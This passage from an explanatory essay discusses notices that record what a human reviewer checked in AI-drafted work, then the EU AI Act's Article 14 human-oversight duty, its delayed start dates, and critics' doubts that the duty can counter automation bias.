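| Later amendments to the contract | Did not check | Unknown |
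| Important clauses missing from the summary | Did not check | Unknown |

The last two rows may be the most useful because they show the next reader where to look. A notice could also include the reviewer's record on planted errors. In the worked example with 100 drafts, that record would have lowered the reader's confidence in each approved draft from 97% to the correct 86%.

It is uncertain whether readers would use such a notice, because the label experiments tested phrases such as "AI with human assistance", not detailed records of what someone had checked. A busy colleague may see that the table exists and read no further. People who write many notices will also be tempted to copy the last one. Recording the page or clause behind each result makes copying harder and lets an auditor repeat a few of the checks.

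### The European Union's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring. Under the current text of *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

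The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of this tendency and to override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

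None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (8 July 2026) amended the Act and delayed its new rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

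Critics doubt that the duty will achieve much by itself. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause automation bias. They also argue that a requirement about awareness is hard to enforce. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one speaker warns that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying once someone is reviewing the output.

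The experiments support these doubts about awareness, since neither the warning to Skitka's students nor the course for doctors in Pakistan stopped people from following wrong advice. The requirement for effective oversight could do more if regulators take it to mean that overseers need access to the evidence and enough time to use it. But Article 14 doesn't limit how many errors an overseer may miss, or require anyone to plant errors and count how many the overseer catches.
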